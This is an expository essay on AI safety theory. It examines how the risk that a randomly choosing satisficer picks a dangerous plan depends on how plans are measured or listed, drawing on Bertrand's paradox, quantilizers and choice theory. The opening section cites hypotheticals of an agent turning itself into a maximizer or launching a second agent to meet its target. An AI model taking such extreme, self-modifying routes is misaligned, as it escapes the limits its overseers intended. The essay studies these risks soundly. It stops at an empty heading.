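# Choosing at random among acceptable plans: how the risk depends on the way plans are described

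## The selection rule and what "uniformly" leaves open

In decision theory, a satisficer accepts any option that is good enough by some fixed standard, while a maximizer looks for the best option. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which set out to replace the maximizing "economic man" of traditional theory. Simon's chooser has an aspiration level, a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. A year later he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general "optimize". *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical critique of satisficing, gives the example of selling a house, where an optimizer wants the best possible price and a satisficer stops searching once a price is good enough. Machine-learning researchers use the word in much the same sense. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng,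 Ma and Zhu (2025) study a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with different average rewards, and count an option as satisficing if its average reward exceeds a threshold.

Writers on AI safety took up satisficing because maximizing looks dangerous whenever the stated goal leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why this happens. If the objective depends on only some of the variables that an agent can affect, a maximizer will often push the others to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them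 for even a tiny gain on the objective.

Choosing at random among acceptable plans removes that pressure. A uniformly random satisficer is equally likely to select any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, where expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility beyond the threshold does not raise a plan's chance of selection, so the agent does not favour any plan for being extreme. MIRI says cautiously that agents that try for good strategies, but not maximally good ones, "seem less likely" to come up with extraordinary ones. This caution is warranted, because if nine in ten acceptable plans are extreme, the agent will still pick an extreme plan nine times in ten.

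### A threshold does not determine a choice

*Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, a March 2015 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page, describes an agent that values paperclips and needs an expected utility of only 0.5. The agent can meet this target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer that then presses the button, or by releasing a second agent to convert the universe into cream cheese and pressing the button afterwards. In a 2011 post, Armstrong had argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would find it easy to meet its target by becoming a maximizer. By 2015 he thought the deeper problem was that the design leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, so any restraint has to be added deliberately.

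A threshold on expected utility also admits plans that will probably fall short of it. Suppose the agent must make at least nine paperclips in expectation. A plan that is certain to make twenty qualifies, but so does one with a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million and otherwise none, since its expectation is ten.

Choosing among acceptable options requires a further rule, and the traditional one is to take the first that turns up. Taylor and colleagues discuss this rule in relation to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that designers build satisficing agents. They grant that it would work if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones. Their counterexample is a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and that strategy may well be acceptable.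 Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. The outcome then depends on the order of the search, which is unrelated to the merits of the plans.

Selecting a plan at random keeps the order of search from determining the result. But random selection needs a rule that gives each plan a probability, and "uniformly" provides one only once we have decided what counts as one plan.

### Options, weights and the risk

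The setting has four parts. A space of options contains everything the agent could choose. The acceptable set S contains the options that reach the threshold. The dangerous set D contains the options whose execution would do serious harm, whether or not they are acceptable. Finally, a reference measure m fixes how much weight each set of options has before anyone applies the threshold. The chance that a uniformly random satisficer makes a dangerous pick is then

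**risk = m(D ∩ S) / m(S)**

where D ∩ S stands for the options that are both dangerous and acceptable. Dangerous options outside S drop out of the calculation, since the agent never takes them. A world full of terrible plans that would not achieve the goal poses no risk from this particular agent.

A measure is a rule that gives sets of options a size. Sizes are never negative, and the combined size of two sets with no member in common is the sum of their sizes. The simplest measure is a count. If twelve plans are acceptable and three of those are dangerous, the risk is 3/12, or 25%. Counting already involves a decision to give every item on the list a weight of one. If one of the three dangerous plans gets a weight of four instead, perhaps because somebody has noticed four ways of carrying it out, the risk becomes 6/15, or 40%, even though the plans themselves haven't changed.

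Counting does not work when options vary continuously. Suppose that a plan consists of setting a valve somewhere between 0 and 10, that settings from 4 to 9 achieve the goal, and that settings above 8 burst a pipe. The acceptable range and its dangerous part both contain infinitely many settings, so dividing one count by the other gives no definite risk. We can divide their lengths instead. The acceptable range has length 5 and its dangerous part has length 1, so the risk is 20%. With two valves we would use area, and with three, volume. Any single exact setting has length zero, so giving every setting equal weight does not determine the risk. "Uniform" now means that ranges of equal length have equal weight, and length depends on the scale used, such as degrees of turn on the valve or litres per minute through the pipe.

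Only the ratios between weights matter in the formula, so m does not have to add up to one, but m(S) must be finite and greater than zero or the fraction is undefined. If no acceptable option is dangerous, the risk is zero under every measure for which the fraction is defined, and if all of them are dangerous, it is one. The choice of measure matters when S contains both dangerous and safe options, as in Armstrong's paperclip example. There, "most acceptable plans are dangerous" is a claim about m as well as about the plans (Alexander Turner's theorem on satisficers counts goals instead).

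### Infinite lists

A uniform distribution over a finite list of n plans gives each plan a probability of 1/n, but no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list. Suppose every plan on such a list had the same probability p. If p is greater than zero, any collection of more than 1/p plans has a total probability above one. For example, if p is one in a million, the first two million plans have a total probability of two. If p is zero, the probabilities add up to zero, but they must add up to one because the agent is certain to pick a plan.

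If we choose uniformly among the first N plans and let N grow without limit, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many safe plans and infinitely many dangerous ones, all of them acceptable. If the list alternates between safe and dangerous, the dangerous share of the first N plans tends to a half. If it puts nine safe plans before each dangerous one, the share tends to a tenth. Both lists can contain the same plans, because neither kind ever runs out. Uniform assignments do exist under a weaker notion of probability, in which probabilities only have to add up over finitely many separate sets. But they give each plan a probability of zero, and different assignments can give the same infinite set different probabilities, which the risk formula depends on.

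If plans are texts, the list of possible plans is infinite, because a text can be any length. To pick one at random, we have to cap the length or weight some plans more heavily than others, and either step is a choice of measure.

### A fixed threshold and a fixed fraction

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, ranks the options by expected utility, and samples at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1%. The designer deliberately chooses the base distribution as a reference measure; MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI also calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, which fairly describes its spirit. But the quantilizer and the uniformly random satisficer hold different things fixed, so they respond differently to a change of measure.

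With a threshold, membership of S depends only on expected utilities, so changing the measure changes only the weights inside S. With a quantilizer, changing the base distribution also moves the utility cut-off, and so changes which options the agent might take. *When to use quantilization*, a February 2019 post by the researcher Ryan Carey, defines a quantilizer as an agent that returns a random action from the top q proportion of the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines the cut-off as the lowest level of utility such that actions above it have a combined probability of at most q under the base distribution. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.

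An example with five plans shows the difference. An agent has to get a consignment of medicine across a border. A plan's expected utility is the average percentage of the consignment that arrives by Friday. One plan, breaking into the customs database, is dangerous. The threshold agent accepts any plan that scores 70 or more, and the quantilizer samples from the best 40%. The last three columns of the table give each plan's weight, in percent, under three reference measures.

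| Plan | Expected utility | Equal weights | Heavy on the break-in | Heavy on slow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into customs database (dangerous) | 95 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Air freight | 85 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Road courier | 75 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Rail | 50 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| Ordinary post | 20 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| **Risk with threshold 70** | | **33%** | **57%** | **25%** |
| **Risk with best 40%** | | **50%** | **100%** | **12.5%** |

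The threshold agent chooses among the same three plans in every column: the break-in, air freight and the road courier. Its risk changes only because their relative weights change. With equal weights, the risk is 1/3. When the break-in has a weight of 40 and the other two have 15 each, the risk is 40/70.

The quantilizer's list changes from column to column. Under equal weights, the break-in and air freight together fill the best 40%. In the next column, the break-in fills it alone, so the agent is certain to choose that dangerous plan. In the last column, the top three plans have a combined weight of only 20, so the other half of the best 40% comes from rail, which the threshold agent would reject.

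A uniformly random satisficer behaves exactly like a quantilizer whose q equals the share of the total weight that lies in S. In the example, that share is 60%, then 70%, then 20%, so the fraction changes with the measure when the threshold is fixed. If the fraction is instead fixed at 40%, the effective threshold changes from 85 to 95 to 50.

Neither rule is always safer. The quantilizer does worse than the threshold agent under the first two measures and better under the third, but there it sends the medicine by rail half the time. Taylor and colleagues regard the tension between safety and effectiveness as the main problem with quantilizers. The designer needs a measure under which random sampling is safe and a random action from the top 1% will probably accomplish the task. MIRI likewise warns that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies the distribution, even though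 it comes with a bound on expected cost relative to that distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design. A proponent of risk-averse AI systems, in a comment thread on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, describes how to train one as an open problem.

### What could have equal weight

The five plans in the table were given, but an actual agent has no such list until somebody decides what counts as one item. There are four main candidates for what should get equal weight. An action sequence is the series of steps an agent takes from beginning to end. A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every situation the agent could meet, including situations that never come up. An outcome is the final result of a plan, with all routes to the same result treated as one option. A written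 description is the text or program that specifies a plan. In the medicine example, "send it by air" might be a single outcome, a few hundred policies that differ in what to do about a cancelled flight, many thousands of action sequences, and any number of written descriptions.

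## Bertrand's paradox and how far a change of variables can move the risk

When plans vary continuously, people can agree on what the plans are and still disagree about the risk. Two engineers might disagree this way if one measured the valve by its turn and the other by its flow. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of disagreement in his 1889 textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, and his best-known example is now called Bertrand's paradox.

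A simpler example from the book appears in translation in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017). Someone picks a number at random between 0 and 100, and Bertrand asks how likely it is to be greater than 50. Half of the range lies above 50, so the probability seems to be 1/2. But the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500. The square ranges from 0 to 10,000, and three-quarters of that range lies above 2,500, so the probability also seems to be 3/4.

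Both answers rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities about which we are equally ignorant. Bertrand himself concluded that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases "is not a sufficient indication" of what to do, as translated by Nicholas Shackel (2007) in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. Bru explains in *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*, a study of Bertrand's textbook, that Bertrand officially accepted equal chances only for draws from an urn with finitely many balls. For continuous quantities, he preferred to rely on observed frequencies.

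Philosophers mostly discuss the principle as a rule for what to believe. For a uniformly random satisficer, the probabilities come from the program that selects the plan, so a finished agent involves no contradiction. The difficulty arises earlier, when a designer or critic has to choose a scale.

### The chord problem

A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. Draw one at random, and compare it with the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. How likely is the chord to be longer? (Bertrand asked how likely it is to be shorter, but later writers have turned the question round.)

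Let the circle have radius 1. The sides of the triangle have length √3 and lie 1/2 from the centre. Chords get shorter as they move away from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. Bertrand reached three different probabilities that a random chord is longer than the side, and Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, derive all three.

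The probability is 1/3 if one end of the chord is fixed at a corner of the triangle and the other is chosen uniformly along the circle. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side only if its free end lands on the arc opposite the fixed corner.

The answer 1/2 comes from fixing the chord's direction and sliding the chord across the circle. Its midpoint moves along a diameter of length 2, and the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when the midpoint is in the central stretch of length 1.

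The probability is 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle, with equal weight on equal areas. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle exactly when its midpoint falls within a smaller circle of radius 1/2 with the same center. That circle has area π/4, a quarter of the full circle's area, π.

We can compare the three calculations by writing each in terms of d, the chord's distance from the centre, which runs from 0 to 1. Sliding the chord gives equal weight to equal ranges of d. Picking the midpoint by area gives equal weight to equal ranges of d², because the area within distance d of the centre is proportional to d². Picking the free end gives equal weight to equal ranges of the angle whose sine is d, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. A chord is long when d is below 1/2, which is the same as d² being below 1/4 or the angle being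 below 30 degrees. The probability of a long chord is therefore 1/2 when d is weighted evenly, 1/4 when d² is, and 1/3 when the angle is.

*Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) explains the paradox in the same way, using pairs of coordinates. If we fix one probability distribution over chords, all three calculations give the same answer, but only one of the three pairs of coordinates can be uniformly distributed.

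Shackel tries to rule out the answer 1/4. All diameters share one midpoint, the centre, so picking midpoints by area gives the whole set of diameters a probability of zero, which Shackel finds objectionable for such a large and connected set. But this objection would also rule out the other two methods, because they too give the set of diameters a probability of zero.

Writers disagree about whether Bertrand posed one question or several. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi point out that the contradiction disappears if we state each answer together with the method of drawing the chord that produced it. *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded* (2015) calls absurd the view that the problem has a unique solution when properly posed. Shackel replies that Bertrand's question is clear enough, since it asks about random choice in general. The principle of indifference was supposed to turn ignorance into probabilities,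 so ignorance of the method should not stop it. Some authors have also tried to single out one answer by appealing to symmetry. For random choice among plans, we don't need to decide whether Bertrand's question was defective, because all these writers accept that "at random" gives a probability only when something further is specified, such as a method, a measure or a symmetry.

### Cubes, wine and water

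In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses an example with less geometry. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. This is logically equivalent to each side having an area of at most 1 cm², and to the cube having a volume of at most 1 cm³. Edge lengths run from 0 to 2 cm, so equal weight on length gives a probability of 1/2. Side areas run from 0 to 4 cm², so equal weight on area gives 1/4. Volumes run from 0 to 8 cm³, so equal weight on volume gives 1/8.

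Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses the same factory to argue that the hard part of the principle is explaining which alternatives are similar enough to warrant equal probabilities. Two 1 cm ranges of length are equally wide, but they can correspond to volume ranges of very different widths, so they are similar in one respect and dissimilar in another.

Van Fraassen also discusses a puzzle from Richard von Mises about a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. How likely is it that at least 5 cc is water? The amount of water runs from 1 to 9 cc, so equal weight per cc gives 1/2. We could instead describe the mixture by the ratio of wine to water, which runs from 1/9 to 9. At least 5 cc of water means a ratio of at most 1, and the interval from 1/9 to 1 is a tenth of the range, so equal weight on this ratio gives 1/10. Equal weight on the inverted ratio,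 water to wine, gives 9/10. It would be hard to defend either ratio as the more natural one.

A uniform distribution can still make good predictions. Van Fraassen describes the problem of Buffon's needle, in which someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's distance from the nearest line and its angle are both uniformly distributed, the probability that it touches a line is 1/π, or about 0.32. Experiments have agreed very well with this figure. But they support a claim about how needles fall, and there is no comparable natural fact about how an agent chooses among plans, because that distribution depends on how the designer writes the program.

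### The change-of-variables rule

All these examples work by the same mechanism. Let x be a quantity, such as edge length, and let u = g(x) be a smooth relabelling of it, such as volume. "Smooth" means that g has a derivative g′, its rate of change, with no jumps. A narrow range of x with width w becomes a range of u with a width of about g′(x) times w. If equal ranges of u have equal weight, a range of x therefore has more weight where g′ is large. In terms of density, which is the weight per unit of a quantity, the rule is

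**density in x = density in u × |g′(x)|**

The vertical bars drop a minus sign, so that the rule also covers relabellings that run in the opposite direction, such as 1/x.

For the cubes, u = x³ and the derivative is 3x². Weighting all volumes equally gives volume a constant density of 1/8 per cubic centimetre, so edge length has a density of 3x²/8 per centimetre. A narrow range of lengths near 2 cm therefore has sixteen times the weight of an equally narrow range near 0.5 cm. The total weight from 0 to 1 cm is 1/8, as before.

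If g is linear, its derivative is constant, so equal weight on u is also equal weight on x. Switching from centimetres to inches, or from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect the probabilities. If g is not linear, its derivative varies, so a distribution that is uniform in u cannot be uniform in x. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* makes the same point.

Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the paradox as a proof that a kind of invariance fails. Two people can label the same events differently, each use the uniform measure that suits their labels, and get different probabilities.

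Shackel explains that on a continuum, the principle of indifference has to give equal probabilities to sets of equal size, so it needs a measure of size first. Chords do not come with a measure, so Bertrand borrows one by pairing them with points on a line or in a disc and using length or area there. The pairing alone does not justify the borrowed measure, because we can pair off the points of any two line segments, even if one is twice as long as the other.

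### Plans that use between 1 and 100 units

Plans also differ in continuous ways, such as how much money, time or energy they use. Suppose an agent draws electricity from a shared grid, and a single number r, the units it draws, fully describes each plan. Plans are acceptable if they draw between 1 and 100 units, but those that draw more than 50 are dangerous because a nearby hospital loses power.

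The acceptable range has length 99, and its dangerous part has length 50. If every unit has equal weight, the risk is 50/99, or about 0.505.

An engineer might prefer a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling equal weight, so that plans that draw between 1 and 2 units have the same total weight as plans that draw between 50 and 100. The range from 1 to 100 contains about 6.64 doublings, and only the last is dangerous, so the risk is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.151.

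Somebody interested in efficiency might describe a plan by 1/r, or equivalently by 100/r, the number of such plans that 100 units could supply. This number runs from 1 to 100, and the dangerous plans are those below 2. Equal weight on this scale gives a risk of 1/99, or about 0.010.

The risk falls by a factor of 50 between the first and last of these calculations, although the plans, the threshold and the danger to the hospital stay the same. By the change-of-variables rule, the weight per unit of r is constant on the ordinary scale, proportional to 1/r on the logarithmic scale and to 1/r² on the reciprocal scale. Both alternative scales reduce the risk because the dangerous plans are the large ones. Equal weight on r² would raise it to 7,500/9,999, or about 0.750.

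Putting equal weight on other powers of r moves the risk further in both directions, to about 0.992 for r⁷ and about 0.0003 for 1/r².

### A relabelling can produce any risk strictly between 0 and 1

The electricity example generalizes. Suppose a continuous quantity x describes the acceptable plans, the acceptable values of x have finite total length, and the dangerous and harmless values each fill at least one interval of positive length. Then for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, some smooth relabelling of x makes a uniformly random satisficer pick a dangerous plan with probability p.

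To prove this, let L be the total length of the dangerous acceptable plans and H the total length of the harmless ones. Choose an interval inside each group. On each interval, place a smooth bump, a function that is positive inside the interval, zero outside it, and encloses an area of 1. Now define a weight for every x:

**w(x) = 1 + s × (bump on dangerous plans) + t × (bump on harmless plans)**

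where s and t are zero or positive. Let the new label g(x) be the area under w up to the point x. Since w is at least 1 everywhere, g always increases, so different plans keep different labels and we can convert back and forth. The derivative of g is w, so equal weight on the new label gives each plan a density proportional to w. The risk is therefore

**risk = (L + s) / (L + H + s + t)**

The risk under the old label is L/(L + H). If p is at least that large, setting t = 0 and s = (p(L + H) − L)/(1 − p) makes the risk equal to p. If p is smaller, setting s = 0 and t = L/p − (L + H) does the same. This completes the proof.

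For the grid, L is 50 and H is 49. A risk of 99% requires s = 4,801, and a risk of 1% requires t = 4,901. The risk cannot reach exactly 0 or 1 in this proof, because every interval of plans keeps some positive weight.

Shackel remarks informally that there are infinitely many ways to borrow a measure for chords, so we could probably get any answer we like. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi confirm this for the chord problem with a simple family of distributions. They slide the chord across the circle as before, with a constant density of p where the chord is long and 1 − p where it is short. The long-chord and short-chord positions each have a total length of 1, so the probability of a long chord is p. Their density jumps where long chords meet short ones, while the proof above uses bumps that avoid any jump.

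Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, builds a more careful, formal version of the principle of indifference, but it does not narrow the range. It requires equal probabilities only when swapping the names in a problem leaves all the stated information unchanged. In the chord problem, this means that rotating the circle must not affect the probabilities. Bertrand's three distributions all meet this condition, and Swanson proves that for every p from 0 to 1, some distribution that meets it gives long chords a probability of p.

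Swanson also shows that adding a definition can change what his principle requires. If we know only that a number c lies between 0 and 1, the principle places no restriction on its distribution. If we also name the number 1 − c, our information does not distinguish the two numbers, so the distribution of c must be symmetric about 1/2. If we instead name the number that equals 1 − 2c when c is at most 1/3 and (1 − c)/2 when c is larger, the principle requires c to fall below 1/3 with probability 1/2. According to Swanson, such a definition alters the problem because we lose track of which number was the original.

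Smoothness alone does not exclude extreme answers. To exclude them, we need some further reason to prefer certain scales. A critic could reasonably reject the scale with a bump of weight 4,801 because nobody would describe plans that way, but the familiar powers of r already cover most of the range in the electricity example.

Changing how the plans are described cannot change the risk if none of the acceptable plans are dangerous or if all of them are. A smooth relabelling also leaves the risk unchanged when the dangerous plans are isolated points, such as a valve setting of exactly 7, because a single point still has length zero after the relabelling. If a finite list counts each plan once, renaming the plans doesn't change the risk, but splitting or merging entries can.

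### A limit on how far the odds can move

The risk can take any value only because the proof allows the weights to change by any amount. Limiting that change also limits how far the risk can move. The limit is easiest to state in terms of odds, the weight of the dangerous acceptable plans divided by the weight of the harmless ones. A risk of 50/99 corresponds to odds of 50/49.

Take two reference measures, m₁ and m₂. Let f be the density of m₂ relative to m₁, meaning the factor by which the weight near a plan changes when we switch from m₁ to m₂. Suppose that f stays between two positive numbers a and b everywhere on S. Then the dangerous plans have at most b times their old weight, and the harmless plans have at least a times theirs:

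**m₂(D ∩ S) ≤ b × m₁(D ∩ S)**

**m₂(S without D) ≥ a × m₁(S without D)**

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the new odds of danger are at most b/a times the old odds. The same argument with a and b exchanged shows that they are at least a/b times the old odds. So the odds change by a factor of at most b/a in either direction. Multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies a and b by the same constant, so it does not change b/a.

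The following table shows whether the limit holds in the electricity example. It compares each alternative scale against equal weight per unit, which gives odds of 50/49, or about 1.02.

| Scale with equal weight | Weight of a unit at r, up to a constant | Largest possible change, b/a | New odds | Actual change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r² | r | 100 | 3.00 | up by a factor of 2.9 |
| log r | 1/r | 100 | 0.177 | down by a factor of 5.8 |
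| 1/r | 1/r² | 10,000 | 0.0102 | down by a factor of 100 |

The actual changes are much smaller than the limit. The exact factor is the average of f over the dangerous plans divided by its average over the harmless ones, both taken under m₁. On the reciprocal scale, 1/r² averages 0.0002 above 50 units and 0.02 below, which gives the factor of 100. To reach the limit, f would have to equal b on nearly all plans of one kind and a on nearly all plans of the other.

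A large change in weights, even one that multiplies the weight of some plans by a million, leaves the risk unchanged if the average multiplier is the same for dangerous and harmless plans. In the electricity example the averages differ, because both the danger and the weight depend on how much electricity a plan draws.

### How much a near-total majority proves

Suppose 99.9% of acceptable plans are dangerous under one measure, so the odds of danger are 999 to 1. How strongly this supports the claim that random choice is dangerous depends on which other measures we take seriously. If all of them stay within a ratio b/a of the original, the limit on the odds gives the lowest risk that any of them could produce.

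| Largest b/a among rival measures | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If the rival measures have no limit of this kind, the relabelling proof applies and the risk can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, whether the majority is 60% or a billionth short of 100%. A larger majority is stronger evidence only if the rivals are limited in some way, because overturning it then requires a larger b/a. To bring the risk below a half, b/a has to exceed the original odds.

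When plans involve many quantities, the share that counts as dangerous can easily go from a large majority to a small minority, depending on how the plans are described. Suppose the agent now draws between 1 and 100 units from each of ten separate grids, and a plan is dangerous if it draws more than 50 units from any of them. With equal weight per unit on every grid, a plan is harmless with probability (49/99)¹⁰, which is less than one in a thousand, so the risk is about 99.9%. The risk falls to about 80% with equal weight on the logarithm of each amount, and to about 9.7% with equal weight on the reciprocal.

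The limit on the odds is much looser here as well. Switching one grid to the reciprocal scale allows b/a to be 10,000, and the ratios multiply across grids, so ten grids allow 10⁴⁰. To make the 99.9% informative, we would need a reason to restrict the weights on each grid much more tightly. If the relative weights on each grid could vary by at most a factor of two, b/a would be at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The original odds are about 1,132 to 1, so the risk would be at least 52% under every remaining measure.

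## Duplicates and the grain of options

Equal weighting over a finite list of plans depends on how finely somebody has divided them, because that determines the number of entries. This is true even though a finite list, unlike a continuous quantity, has no scale to choose.

Suppose the agent with the medicine consignment now has ten acceptable plans. Nine are harmless and the tenth is the break-in at the customs database, so the risk is 1/10. Whoever compiles the list then decides to enter the break-in once for each minute at which it could start. With k start times, the list has 9 + k entries, and

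**risk = k / (9 + k)**

With nine start times listed, the risk is 1/2. Listing 91, one for every minute from 9:00 to 10:30, raises the risk to 91/100, even though the agent can do the same things as before.

Listing the harmless plans in more detail lowers the risk. If each of them has j versions and the break-in has k, the risk is k/(9j + k), so eleven versions of each harmless plan and one of the break-in bring it down to 1%. We can reach any fraction a/b strictly between 0 and 1 by listing 9a versions of the break-in and b − a versions of each harmless plan. As with a change of scale, the risk stays at 1/10 if dangerous and harmless plans have the same number of versions on average, but there is little reason to expect this, because some plans leave many more details open than others.

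### Red buses and blue buses

Choice theorists have argued about duplicates since 1960. A year earlier, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed a model in which each option has a positive value, and the chance of choosing it is its value divided by the total value of all available options. Luce derived this formula from a form of his choice axiom, which requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on what else is available, as the statistician Rodríguez explains. The formula is still widely used in economics, where it is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024).

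A uniformly random satisficer obeys the axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that a random choice rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it finds the best options under some preference and then breaks ties consistently, so that removing some options leaves the relative chances of the rest unchanged. The satisficer meets this condition because it treats all acceptable plans as tied for best and breaks the tie evenly.

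The economist Gerard Debreu objected that Luce's formula mishandles near-identical options. The usual example uses buses, following Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice models. A traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in its paint. If the traveller is also indifferent between the buses, Luce's formula gives all three options a probability of 1/3, so the chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. We would expect the car to keep its 1/2 and the buses to share the other half, which is how Blavatskyy (2023) states Debreu's point. But then adding the red bus raises the odds of the car against the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom.

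With n colours of bus, the formula gives buses a combined probability of n/(n + 1). The arithmetic is the same as for the break-in, except that there is one alternative instead of nine.

In the traveller example, the dispute is about which model predicts what people do, whereas a designer can decide whether an agent should obey Luce's axiom. To keep the risk at 1/10 when the break-in is listed twice, the designer must give each of its listings a probability of 1/20 and keep every harmless plan at 1/10. This violates the axiom because the weight of a listing then depends on what else is on the list.

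### A rule that ignores duplicates

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, work out a rule of this kind. They call two sets of options duplicates if exchanging one for the other never changes the chance of choosing anything outside both sets. Red and blue buses are duplicates for a traveller who doesn't care about colour. Their main requirement is that adding a duplicate of an existing option should not affect the chances of options that have nothing in common with it.

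Their "attribute rule" first picks an attribute that at least one available option has, with a probability proportional to the attribute's value. It then picks an option with that attribute, favouring options that have it more strongly. In one of their examples, being a bus has a value of 3 and being a train has a value of 2, so the rule chooses a single bus over the train with probability 3/5. With three buses, each bus has a probability of 1/5 and the train still has 2/5. Luce's formula, fitted to the same pairwise odds, would give the train only 2/11, or about 18%.

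Options can also overlap without being copies. Gul and colleagues describe a traveller who is indifferent between two destinations and doesn't care which airline they fly. A large airline flies to both destinations, and two small airlines fly to one each. The traveller chooses the large airline 3/4 of the time when the alternative is either small one, but only half the time when both small ones are available, because together they duplicate the large one.

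If the options are varied enough, the attribute rules are the only ones that ignore duplicates and satisfy a weaker version of Luce's axiom limited to options that do not overlap. For the medicine agent, we could give the break-in and each harmless plan its own attribute, all with equal values. The risk would then be 1/10 for any number of start times.

This requires someone to specify the attributes. Gul and colleagues infer them from observed choices. They insist that duplicates are a property of the choice rule rather than the objects, since a traveller who cares about colour treats the two buses as different. A uniformly random satisficer has no such tastes to observe. Replacing one acceptable plan with another leaves every remaining plan's chance unchanged, so by their definition the break-in is a duplicate of ordinary air freight. The designer therefore has to supply the attributes,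 because they can't be inferred from the satisficer's choices.

Making decisions in stages can also create duplicates. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among the actions available at the first stage. If it is offered four results at once, it picks the first with probability 1/4. If it can either take the first result or postpone a choice among the other three, that probability rises to 1/2. Adding a third action, which postpones a choice between only two of those three, lowers it to 1/3. Gul and colleagues add an axiom that makes all three probabilities equal.

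Even their rule does not remove every effect of how the options are presented. Suppose two equally valued results are each available at three successive stages, and the agent can wait at the first two. Each result has a probability of 1/2. Deleting one result from the last stage raises that result's overall probability to 13/24, because the agent has less reason to put off choosing it.

### Clones and near-copies

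Voting theorists have a similar requirement, called independence of clones. Adding a candidate who is equivalent to an existing one should not change the outcome of an election. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, trace the idea to Tideman (1987) and apply it to training language models on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm turns the comparisons into a score for each answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a standard scoring algorithm is sensitive to near-copies. To illustrate this, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and judge them in place of people. Adding near-copies to the data changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art.

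They repair the algorithm by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. After this repair, adding near-copies hardly changed the scores for Paris. But the method would be risky for choosing plans, because a dangerous variant of a harmless plan could get nearly all of the weight the two share. In their own numerical example, three options at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth option is then added a tenth of a side away from one of the options weighted 0.375. The two together have a weight of 0.42, close to the original's 0.375, but the new option gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025.

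In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object to this uneven division. They instead assign one unit to each point within some radius r of at least one option, and divide that unit equally among all the options within r of the point. An option's weight is its share of the total units.

To apply this to the 91 break-ins, suppose they lie one minute apart on a line, with each harmless plan far from everything else. For r of at least half a minute, the break-ins together cover 90 + 2r minutes and each harmless plan covers 2r, so the risk is (90 + 2r)/(90 + 20r). A radius of half a minute gives 91%, as if every version were a separate plan. Five minutes gives 53%, and 450 minutes gives 11%, almost as if there were only one break-in. Someone therefore has to choose the grain by choosing the radius.

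Berriaud and Wattenhofer also leave the choice of distance to the user, and they show that some reasonable demands on the weights conflict even after the distance is fixed. Consider three options close together and a fourth far away. If near-copies are to share the weight of a single option, the three should together get about half the total. When they are equally far apart, symmetry gives each about 1/6. When two are much closer to each other than to the third, treating those two as a single option gives them about 1/8 each and the third about 1/4. But all three are still near-copies of one another, so their weights should be almost equal. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the demand that near-copies get almost equal weights and relax the demand on the cluster's total.

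### Merging options that differ only in irrelevant ways

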